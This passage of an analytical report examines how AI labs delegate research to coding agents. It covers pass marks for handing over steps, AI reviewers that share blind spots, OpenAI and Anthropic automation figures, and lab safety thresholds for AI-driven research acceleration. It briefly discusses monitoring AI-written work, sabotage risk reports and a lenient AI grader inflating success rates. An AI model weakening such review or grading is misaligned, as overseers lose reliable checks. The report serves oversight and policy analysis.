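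A developer could estimate *d* by planting known errors in code and counting how many the reviewers find. If they found 36 out of 40, the estimate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77 to 96%. With a harm of 40 hours, the expected loss stays below six hours across this range. With a harm of 200 hours, it runs from 5.6 to 16.7 hours, so the developer would need many more planted errors before deciding. Real errors may also be harder to find than planted ones.

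### Parity, high reliability or easy reversal

Anthropic comes closest to a standard of human parity. It expects that once AI-written code is as good as human-written code, people will stop writing code and only review it. Many of its staff thought in May 2026 that the two were roughly equal, though opinions differed. Parity is easy to explain, and it holds AI to a level of risk the company already accepts. But it doesn't account for the volume of code. If a model makes as many mistakes per change as people do and triples the number of changes, the company gets three times as many mistakes, with few extra reviewers to find them.

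Others want high reliability in absolute terms, or a person who answers for every change. Reliability matters because an experiment is of little use if nobody trusts a negative result, and the researcher who spoke to Owen in 2024 said he could not tell a bad design from an agent's mistake. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute among software developers over whether a person should answer for every change. One side sees human review as the bottleneck limiting the gains from AI, while the other wants people to remain accountable and involved at every step. The software company StrongDM holds an extreme version of the first position and instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

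Demonstrating high reliability takes many attempts. If a model completes *n* independent attempts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 3/*n*. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a model is at least 99% reliable therefore needs about 300 successes in a row, whereas METR normally runs each of its tasks six times.

A developer can instead hand over steps whose results are easy to reverse, even if the model is not very reliable, because this lowers the harm in the break-even rule. If a missed error wastes only ten hours, the pass mark in the example falls to 30% with the check and 45% without it. He and colleagues give advice that is compatible with this approach, although they do not make reversibility the criterion. They advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review and to keep track of the code that people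 no longer read.

Reversing a change only helps if somebody notices the error, and it cannot always undo the consequences. The sparse-attention team can restore an old version of its code in minutes. But if a bug made sparse attention look useless and the team dropped the idea, restoring the code would not make the team reconsider it. Easy reversal is therefore a reasonable standard for tools and routine code, where people tend to notice errors. The case for high reliability is much stronger for code that determines which experiments appear to succeed.

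### When the checker is also an AI

An AI reviewer takes little human time and can read every change. It also avoids the fatigue that, according to *Level Up!*, can lead people to review code superficially or skip the review. But it may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, particularly if both run on the same model.

Suppose two AI reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still catch only 80%. In the example with a harm of 200 hours and no human check, the expected loss is 4.6 hours in the first case and 13.9 in the second. The developer should hand over the step in the first case and keep it in the second, even though each reviewer would get the same score in a separate test. The developer should therefore test the reviewers together, on the same errors.

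AI reviewers may also be weakest where people most need help. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Neither task is code review, but both require judgement about work that no program can mark. An AI reviewer can be more useful when it can run the code and compare the output with a known answer.

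Using an AI judge can also distort the estimate of *p*. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, but another copy of Claude graded the results. If a judge accepted every real success and one in five failures, a model with a true success rate of 70% would score 76%.

People can check an AI reviewer by examining a random sample of the changes it approves. If the model succeeds 70% of the time and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors without rejecting good work, about 4% of the approved changes will be faulty. A person who carefully examines a sample of 100 should then find about four bad ones. If the person finds ten, the reviewer is probably catching only about three quarters of the errors, and the developer should recalculate the pass mark with that figure.

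## How much has been handed over inside the laboratories

A pass mark sets the point at which a developer should hand over a step. Outsiders can learn how much AI companies have actually handed over only from the companies' own figures for what researchers delegate to agents and how the work turns out. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such figures in the second half of 2026. The figures describe real work rather than a test, but researchers choose what to delegate, so the tasks change from month to month. A rising figure may therefore reflect easier tasks as well as better models.

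### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, its second report on how coding agents have changed its research. The company estimated how often agents complete tasks without human intervention, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
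|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents completed a larger share of the longer tasks than they had of the shorter ones in March, but success still depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates for 1 August to 18 October of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for inference code (the software that serves models to users). A Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models.

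If success at launching a run and at monitoring it are independent, an agent would do both without help only about 28% of the time. Even the 79% may be less useful than it sounds, because if some of the failures are faults the agent missed, an expensive run could continue for hours with a problem nobody has noticed.

In its first report, published in September, OpenAI described how it estimates success. An agentic classifier, meaning an AI agent that sorts past sessions into categories, looked at what researchers had asked for and whether they got it. OpenAI used the estimated time a task would take a human as a proxy for its difficulty, and counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine.

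Leaving out uncertain cases can shift the result in either direction. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60%. If the classifier also overestimates how long a task would take a person, for example three hours instead of one, an easy task ends up in the two-to-four-hour group and makes the agents look better at long tasks than they are.

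OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the new figures are not a direct continuation of the September ones. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could explain part of the rise since March.

The task rates show how large this effect could be. If researchers gave agents only monitoring and inference code, and success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code, then increasing monitoring from 20% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

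Something like this probably happened. In the September data, technical help and monitoring were among the categories that grew most noticeably between January and August, and agents do well at both. Those data measure the amount of text agents produce rather than the number of tasks, so they show only the direction of the change. Researchers also increasingly delegated longer and higher-level work, which could have lowered the success rate. The agents' real improvement could therefore be smaller or larger than the doubling in the table.

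OpenAI could separate the two effects by calculating a success rate for each kind of task in both months, then weighting both months' rates by the March proportions. Outsiders can't make this correction with the 79% and 25% figures, which cover only August to October. Newer models have improved on evaluations whose tasks stay the same, so the change in mix is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

### Ramez Naam's reading

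Naam, whose estimate of about 16 minutes for the 80% time horizon inside OpenAI was mentioned in the discussion of pass marks, draws a pessimistic conclusion from the same data. A rough calculation also gives 16 minutes, even though the agents complete nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. A curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two October figures at the middle of each time band, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, because Naam first raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for failures in the agents' tools, and the rough calculation does not.

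On this curve, the 50% horizon is about eight times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with about four times for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The agents' success rate at OpenAI therefore falls quite slowly as tasks get longer, but they also fail at many short tasks. The large differences between kinds of work would produce this pattern, because an agent that cannot write good inference code will probably fail at a half-hour piece of it as well as a four-hour one.

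Naam compares these horizons with forecasts based on general capability scores. The forecasts are almost nine hours for OpenAI and about six for Google, while the measured horizons are only minutes. This makes the forecasts 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, though Google's data cover only one period. Part of the gap comes from METR's human times, since an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. Even a tenfold correction would leave the forecasts about three or four times too long.

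The rest may arise because a benchmark task has a clear goal and automatic marking, while a researcher may give an agent a vague request and change it halfway through. Some likely successes may also not have counted in the November figures because a researcher stepped in to save a few minutes.

Naam also argues that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. This slow growth is weaker evidence than the level of the horizon, because as researchers trust their agents more, they may give them harder tasks of the same length. The measured horizon would then grow slowly even if the models were improving quickly.

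Naam's figure implies that a developer who wants agents to complete 80% of tasks without help can't give them most work that takes longer than 15 minutes. Most researchers at OpenAI don't seem to need that success rate, because they supervise their agents.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

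The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system counts as able to carry out three-day tasks whether it finishes one in ten or nine in ten. If the curve through the October figures continued to 24 hours, or three working days, agents would succeed without help about 17% of the time. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it suggests that the claim and the low success rates can both be true.

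Human direction makes the definition easier to meet. In September OpenAI counted a task as a success even if a researcher had stepped in, which happened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The main November figures include only tasks that agents completed alone. An agent that works for six hours and needs one sentence of correction would fail by the November standard but could still save most of a working day. The agent would save much less if the correction took an expert three hours. Judging how much has been handed over to the intern would therefore require knowing how long the interventions took as well as how many there were.

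The term therefore describes a supervised assistant for tasks a person has already defined. OpenAI reports that people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

OpenAI measures whether agents succeed, while Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does, using Epoch AI's levels from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic has its own models review records of its research and development work and rate how much of each task AI did. It then weights the tasks to turn the ratings into a percentage for each level.

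The share of work at AL4, where AI leads and a person supervises, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes work where AI does large chunks under close direction. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that no measured task ran fully autonomously, which would be AL5.

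The weights can matter as much as the ratings. In the made-up example below, AI leads only one of a team's four kinds of work.

| Work | Level | Share of people's former time | Share of agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring runs | AL4 | 10% | 50% |
| Writing code | AL3 | 50% | 35% |
| Analysing results | AL3 | 20% | 10% |
| Planning | AL1 | 20% | 5% |

If all four count equally, AI leads 25% of the work. Weighted by the time people used to spend, it leads 10%, and weighted by the number of agent sessions, it leads 50%. All three figures would be correct, but the 10% figure is the most useful for estimating how much human time the company could save.

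The models that rated the work could also be wrong. AL3 and AL4 differ mainly in who makes the decisions and joins the pieces together, which may be hard to tell from a record of the work. If 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and the models rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, a true AL4 share of 19% would appear as 26%.

A constant error would not easily explain the rise, however. If half of the work was at AL3 in February and the raters wrongly rated one in ten of those tasks as AL4, at least 5% of the work would have appeared at AL4, but under 1% did. The rise is therefore more convincing than the exact level, provided that Anthropic used the same model and instructions to rate both months. Human raters could check this by rating a random sample from each month.

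AL4 also allows more human help than OpenAI's November measure. Work still counts as AL4 if a person corrects the agent's course and then approves the result, while OpenAI would count the correction as an intervention. The 26% and 46% figures therefore differ both in what counts as a success and in what they are percentages of.

### Who had the ideas behind Astra

OpenAI asked researchers about the main ideas behind two of its models, GPT-6 Astra from September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra from November, because success rates and automation levels don't show who thought of the important ideas. OpenAI also found that planning makes up very little of its agents' output, but that doesn't settle who had the ideas, since an important idea may take one sentence and its code thousands of lines.

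Researchers who worked on pre-training for GPT-6 Astra, the first and largest stage of its training, credited people with every main idea they named, though models had helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports that researchers on the same stage described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

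Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models. The change therefore affected only one part of the work, and the evidence for it is a few people's recollections. Credit is hard to divide in a long conversation, so researchers may overstate their own part or credit an agent with an idea it took from a paper they had not read.

The second case still matters for handover because Codex contributed to the design step, which Owen's interviewees in 2024 expected people to keep for years. Its suggestion turned a failing idea into a working one, much as a colleague's might. But Codex did not take over the step, since a researcher had the original idea and presumably judged the result.

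According to iXBT, OpenAI's staff still think people are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. One pre-training researcher believed people had an advantage in ideas but had no confidence that it would last.

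### Why a share of work is not a speed-up

Amdahl's law, applied earlier to a single step, also gives the speedup for a whole company. If AI takes over the work that fills 80% of the company's working time and does it ten times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6. The speedup would reach five only if AI did its share instantly and people had nothing to add to it. The table gives other combinations.

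| Share of working time handed over | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

The time a task takes with AI includes the time people spend supervising it. If an agent does a ten-hour task in half an hour but a person needs four and a half hours to explain the task and check the result, the work goes twice as fast rather than 20 times as fast. Any time people spend waiting for the result counts too.

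The share in Amdahl's law is measured by how long the work took before the handover. In the example with a speed-up of 3.6, AI's part shrinks from 80 of every 100 hours to 8, while the human part stays at 20. AI then accounts for 29% of the new total of 28 hours. A company could therefore report an AI share of either 80% or 29% for the same speed-up.

New work causes the opposite problem. Suppose engineers still write 100 lines of code a day, and agents add 400 lines of small tools that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the engineers have saved no time on their old work. The tools may still be valuable, but the share of code doesn't measure their value. For example, at the company that He and colleagues studied, most code changes came to carry an AI label, while the number of changes per developer only roughly doubled.

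OpenAI's usage figures need the same caution. Infobae reports that by October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, about 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day at list prices. But an agent can produce much less in an hour than a person, especially if it repeats a failed approach. The cost can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or the software around a model changes. "Researcher" covers everyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

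An OpenAI survey of 101 research staff suggests a more modest effect. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep advanced coding agents for three months. That treats six people with agents as equal to ten without them, which implies an uplift of about 1.7 times. In a separate question, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power. Both questions were hypothetical, and respondents may have been willing to give up more colleagues than they would in practice.

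Gains on particular tasks can be much larger. Testing an experimental tool used to take several days and now takes one day, according to TechRadar. Each researcher also ran more experiments, with a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown as well. More experiments speed up progress only if researchers can find the good ideas and understand the results.

### How much faster the models improve

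The most direct way to look for an overall speed-up is to measure how quickly models improve. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. On OpenAI's own version of the index, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models across the industry have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the difference is weak evidence of an acceleration because the two figures cover different periods and, as iXBT notes, OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version than on the original.

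The evidence from Anthropic is stronger. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company from the inside and estimated that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's role in research and development. If this means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the earlier period.

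Others explain the figure differently. Naam points out that Anthropic had been behind its competitors and that much of its acceleration came from catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. Spending and automation are hard to separate, because a company that finds its agents useful may buy more computing power to run them.

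If METR is right, Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what the automation index means in practice. If the 90% of work at AL3 or above is a share of people's former working time, and progress depends only on working time, AI would need to make that work about 1.8 times as fast to produce an overall speed-up of 1.7. The 26% at AL4 could produce a speed-up of at most 1.35 alone. If AI sped up AL3 and AL4 work equally, most of the gain would come from AL3 work, in which researchers direct the AI closely and still make the decisions.

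### When the gains feed on themselves

An AI system that speeds up research helps build its successor sooner. Whether this leads to ever faster progress depends on how quickly research becomes harder. If each model generation requires *g* times as much research as the last, and AI makes research *h* times as fast with each generation, the time between generations is multiplied by *g*/*h*, so progress accelerates only while *h* is larger than *g*.

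The table shows a simple case in which the first generation takes 12 months and each later generation requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before.

| Effect of AI on research speed | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |
| Doubles it once, after the first generation | 12 months | 9 | 13.5 | 20.3 |
| Doubles it after every generation | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

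The second and third rows look the same at first because both begin with a doubling of research speed. They differ only from the third generation on, when a single doubling no longer offsets the growing difficulty of the research.

Amdahl's law limits how long the third row can continue. By the fourth generation, research has to run eight times as fast as at the start, which is impossible if people still do more than an eighth of the original work at their old speed. A company that has handed over 80% of the work could speed up research at most fivefold. The work people keep limits the pace more as everything else gets faster, so for progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more and more of the remaining steps, including those where it is now weakest.

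Computing time sets another limit. A two-month training run takes just as long when AI writes the code faster, unless AI also makes the training more efficient. AlphaEvolve did this at Google, but the saving was only 1%. Better use of experiments could help more, for example if an agent learned to recognise bad ideas before anyone used computing power to test them.

The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's study observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. thezvi also concludes that a naive extrapolation from the study puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away.

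That extrapolation assumes the growing effect in the third row. METR's figure compares the periods before and after October 2025, and a single increase between them would fit the lasting one-time gain in the second row just as well. An earlier estimate did rise from about 1.7 to 1.9, but according to thezvi this happened when the calculation included more of Anthropic's internal models. Distinguishing the two effects would require a further rise in the rate of progress over the next generations, larger than added spending could explain.

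## Safety thresholds for AI research ability across model generations

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled matters for safety policy as well as forecasts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for how much AI must contribute to AI research before stronger safeguards are due. These thresholds are based on the overall pace of research or on how much of a researcher's job a model can do. No single test measures either. As models improved, all three companies revised their thresholds or the evidence they use.

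### The three policies

The table paraphrases the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The security levels in the last two rows come from RAND, a research institute, and run from 1 to 5 according to the skill of the attackers they should stop. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

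| Policy | Threshold | Evidence | Safeguards due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress | Slope of a capability index, staff reports, a judgement of how much AI contributed | Published risk reports and a safety roadmap; no automatic pause |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | The model helps each researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Tests of research tasks and expert judgement | Stronger security controls |
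| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | The same, plus the observed pace of progress | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025), acceleration | AI has sped up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | Regular early-warning tests | Security at about level 3; a safety case, including for large internal uses |
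| Google DeepMind, version 3, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar total cost | Regular early-warning tests | Security at about level 4; a safety case, including for large internal uses |

Much of the required protection concerns theft, because a stolen model could speed up the thief's research too.

OpenAI's High level is based on how much a model helps each researcher, so by Amdahl's law a model could reach it long before overall progress doubles. Anthropic's threshold is based on overall progress, which is closer to the main worry but takes longer to observe. By the time a developer can confirm that progress has doubled, the models responsible will have been in use for months. OpenAI's Critical level allows for this delay by including both an early sign, the ability of a research agent, and a late one, the pace of progress.

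### How the wording changed

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A revision in October 2024 added a threshold for AI research, which a model could reach either by doing all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in effective training compute. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic defined the acceleration as two years of growth in one year, based on the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. It put that rate at about 35-fold a year, so effective compute would have to grow 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in one year.

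In March 2025 Anthropic split its criteria for AI research ability into two thresholds. The lower one, automating the work of an entry-level researcher, required stronger security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model acting against its instructions. The higher one, dramatically accelerating AI development, required even stronger security.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also removed the formal threshold for AI that can do the work of an entry-level researcher, but kept the one for AI that doubles the pace of progress.

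A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its competitors continue, the least careful companies may set the pace. But a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and a company without a clear lead has the most to lose. Under the new policy, a doubling of progress leads first to an assessment and a public explanation, so the quality of the evidence matters more than it did when failing to meet a safeguard meant stopping.

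OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, treated self-improvement as part of a broader category, model autonomy. The 2025 version made it a separate category and described the High level in terms of a human assistant. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This was a smaller concession to competition than Anthropic's.

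Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration. In February 2025, the company replaced this figure with an unquantified standard of substantial acceleration over historical rates. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time clearly falls short of that standard, and a doubling of the pace of progress would presumably meet it, but the new wording does not specify where between them the threshold lies.

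### When the tests could no longer rule anything out

Anthropic relied heavily on automated tests to assess Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It reasoned that a model that couldn't match a skilled person on research tasks lasting a few hours couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, whose job includes such tasks and much else. Opus 4 fell just short of the expert on the training-code test, which supported the conclusion that it hadn't reached the threshold.

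A low score on these tests is evidence that a model can't replace a researcher, but a high score doesn't show that it can, because a researcher also has to choose experiments, work with colleagues and notice when a result makes no sense. Once models passed the tests, the scores could no longer settle whether they could replace a researcher.

Claude Opus 4.5 passed several of the tests in November 2025, so Anthropic gave more weight to its staff's opinions. It surveyed 18 people, mostly heavy users of its coding agent. Two said the model was close to replacing an entry-level researcher but had important limitations. None thought it could completely automate an entry-level research or engineering job. In February 2026, none of 16 respondents thought Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

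Even if the first 18 people had been a random sample, a result of none out of 18 would be compatible with about 15% of staff believing the model could do the job. Heavy users know a model's weaknesses well, but they also work for the company whose next release may depend on their answers.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it committed to writing sabotage risk reports, to the standard that the lower threshold required, for every later, more capable frontier model. It did this without waiting for staff to agree that a model had reached that threshold, so deciding exactly when a model had become as good as a junior researcher mattered less in practice.

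The table shows how the evidence kept changing with later models. The last two estimates come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Model | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Automated research tasks | Below the expert on the training-code test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Survey of 18 staff | None expected full automation of an entry-level job |
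| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Survey of 16 staff | None expected it to replace an entry-level researcher |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Slope of a capability index, interviews, survey of uplift | Faster progress, which Anthropic credited to people |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Estimate of acceleration | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (autumn 2026) | Estimate of acceleration | About 1.7 times |

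By the time it released Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic had dropped many of the old automated research tasks.

### The slope of a capability index

The index in the later rows is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Anthropic can plot the scores of successive models and check whether the trend gets steeper. The index is much harder to saturate than a single test because Anthropic can keep adding more difficult benchmarks.

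The result depends greatly on where the steeper part begins. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared two possible break points.

| Start of the steeper line | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | about 4.3 |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only two months after releasing Opus 4.6. A trend line that starts at Opus 4.6 therefore annualizes one large jump as though the company could repeat it six times a year, while a line that starts earlier spreads the jump over more time. With so few models, one strong or weak release can move the ratio across the doubling threshold.

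A steep line also doesn't show whether humans or AI sped up progress. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that the gains came from human research, without significant help from AI. It shared further details with external reviewers but didn't publish them because it considered them sensitive research information. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend. This was only weak evidence against a lasting acceleration, because Mythos Preview had had little time to contribute to its successor.

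Anthropic added that even if AI had caused the faster progress, earlier models would have been responsible, not the one it was assessing. Redwood Research thinks this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research substantially, a stronger one should speed it up more. The objection seems right for a policy concerned with future risk, but it would matter little if Anthropic was correct that people had caused the faster progress.

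### The survey of 130 staff

The system card for Mythos Preview also reported a March 2026 survey in which technical staff typically estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched the company's experience of the model. But it estimated that the model had less than doubled overall progress, partly because testing promising ideas still requires computing power.

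According to the Opus 4.7 system card, the survey was an informal, optional Slack poll of staff that received 130 responses. Respondents picked from a fixed list of options, and the question included an example with an uplift of 1.25, which may have influenced the answers. Anthropic warned that quick reactions to such a question were unlikely to be reliable, especially because many employees had moved into different kinds of work as the models improved.

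An opt-in poll can easily overstate the average uplift, because people who get a lot out of AI may be more likely to answer. If the 130 respondents had an average uplift of 4x and another 130 employees who did not answer had an average of 2x, the average for all 260 would be √(4 × 2), or about 2.8x. This is the geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply.

AI also changes which work people do, so an accurate estimate of time saved can overstate the gain in value. Suppose an engineer with AI spends 20 hours on work that used to take 40, and another 20 hours building small tools that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The whole week's work would take 160 hours without AI, so a reported uplift of four would be accurate. But without AI the engineer would have skipped the tools. If the tools are worth only as much as ten hours of the old work, the week produced 50 hours of value in 40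 hours, an uplift of 1.25.

Redwood Research separates several meanings of productivity that this example mixes up. Serial labour acceleration, which it considers the most useful, is how many times faster all employees would have to work, in everything from coding to meetings, to make up for losing AI. Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger the workforce would have to be. Four times as many people get less done than the same people working four times as fast, because they have to divide up the work and keep each other informed. Respondents asked about "productivity" could answer in either sense, or estimate how long last week's tasks would have taken without AI.

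Its own low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview was a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It also predicted well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

In a poll, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model in October reported being about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated such answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff gave them with little effort and an individual's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

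### METR's experiments with developers

METR had good reason to distrust these estimates. In the first half of 2025, it ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

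The developers thought they had worked 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 times as fast as normal, but their actual speed was only 1 / 1.19 = 0.84 times normal. They overstated the effect by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, an estimated uplift of four would really be about 2.7. There's no reason to expect the same factor, because the tools, tasks and people were different, but the experiment shows that even experts can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up.

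METR's finding that AI slowed developers down is now old, and its follow-up suggests the opposite. In an experiment that began in August 2025, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The follow-up had a new problem because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. If AI helped most on those tasks, the experiment understated the gain. METR said in February 2026 that it would change the design.

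The first experiment is strong evidence that people can misjudge their own speed. The second suggests that real gains had grown by late 2025, but it doesn't establish how large they were. Neither supports dividing today's poll results by a fixed correction. A survey that asks staff about their productivity can reveal a change in their enthusiasm, but it is a poor way to measure how far they are from a threshold of exactly two.

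### How much uplift would double progress

Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the observed uplift. Taken literally, this means employees would have to become about 40 times as productive. Redwood Research estimates that serial labour would have to accelerate by a factor of only about 5.3.

Its calculation starts with research on AI itself, such as better algorithms. It assumes that the speed of this research depends on the speed of labour, *L*, and the computing power for experiments, *C*, compared with their original levels:

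research speed = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

If labour and computing power both double, research goes twice as fast. If only labour speeds up, each further increase brings a smaller gain, because there isn't enough computing power to test all the additional ideas. If labour speeds up fourfold (*L* = 4) and computing power stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast.

The calculation then assumes that research produces two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs produce the rest. AI assistance speeds up only the first part, so overall progress becomes

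2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 = about 1.75 times as fast.

The weight on labour is a guess, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the results of Redwood's formula for all three weights.

| Weight on labour | Overall progress if labour is 4 times as fast | If labour is 40 times as fast | Labour speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 2.35 | 21 times |
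| 0.55 | 1.76 | 5.40 | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.09 | 9.15 | 3.7 times |

Anthropic's figure of 40 would require a weight of about 0.25, slightly below the bottom of this range. That weight is not absurd if computing power is the main constraint, but it would mean that making every employee ten times faster would less than double the speed of research. A third model, from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, also gives the objection some support. Redwood Research understands that model to require about an eightfold acceleration.

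Redwood Research accepts that Anthropic's number may have a simpler explanation. Anthropic may have meant that progress would double when answers to its informal poll reached 40, not when employees actually worked 40 times as fast. The exaggeration in the answers and the caution in the estimate would then partly cancel out. But nobody can base a safety threshold on that without knowing how much respondents exaggerate and whether they will exaggerate by the same amount next time.

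Anthropic answered part of the criticism by giving details about the poll, which showed that the figure of four came from quick answers rather than a careful measurement. The details did not settle the dispute over how uplift turns into progress. To help settle it, Redwood Research wanted Anthropic to publish its model of that relationship or have outsiders review it, and wanted a third party to interview employees.

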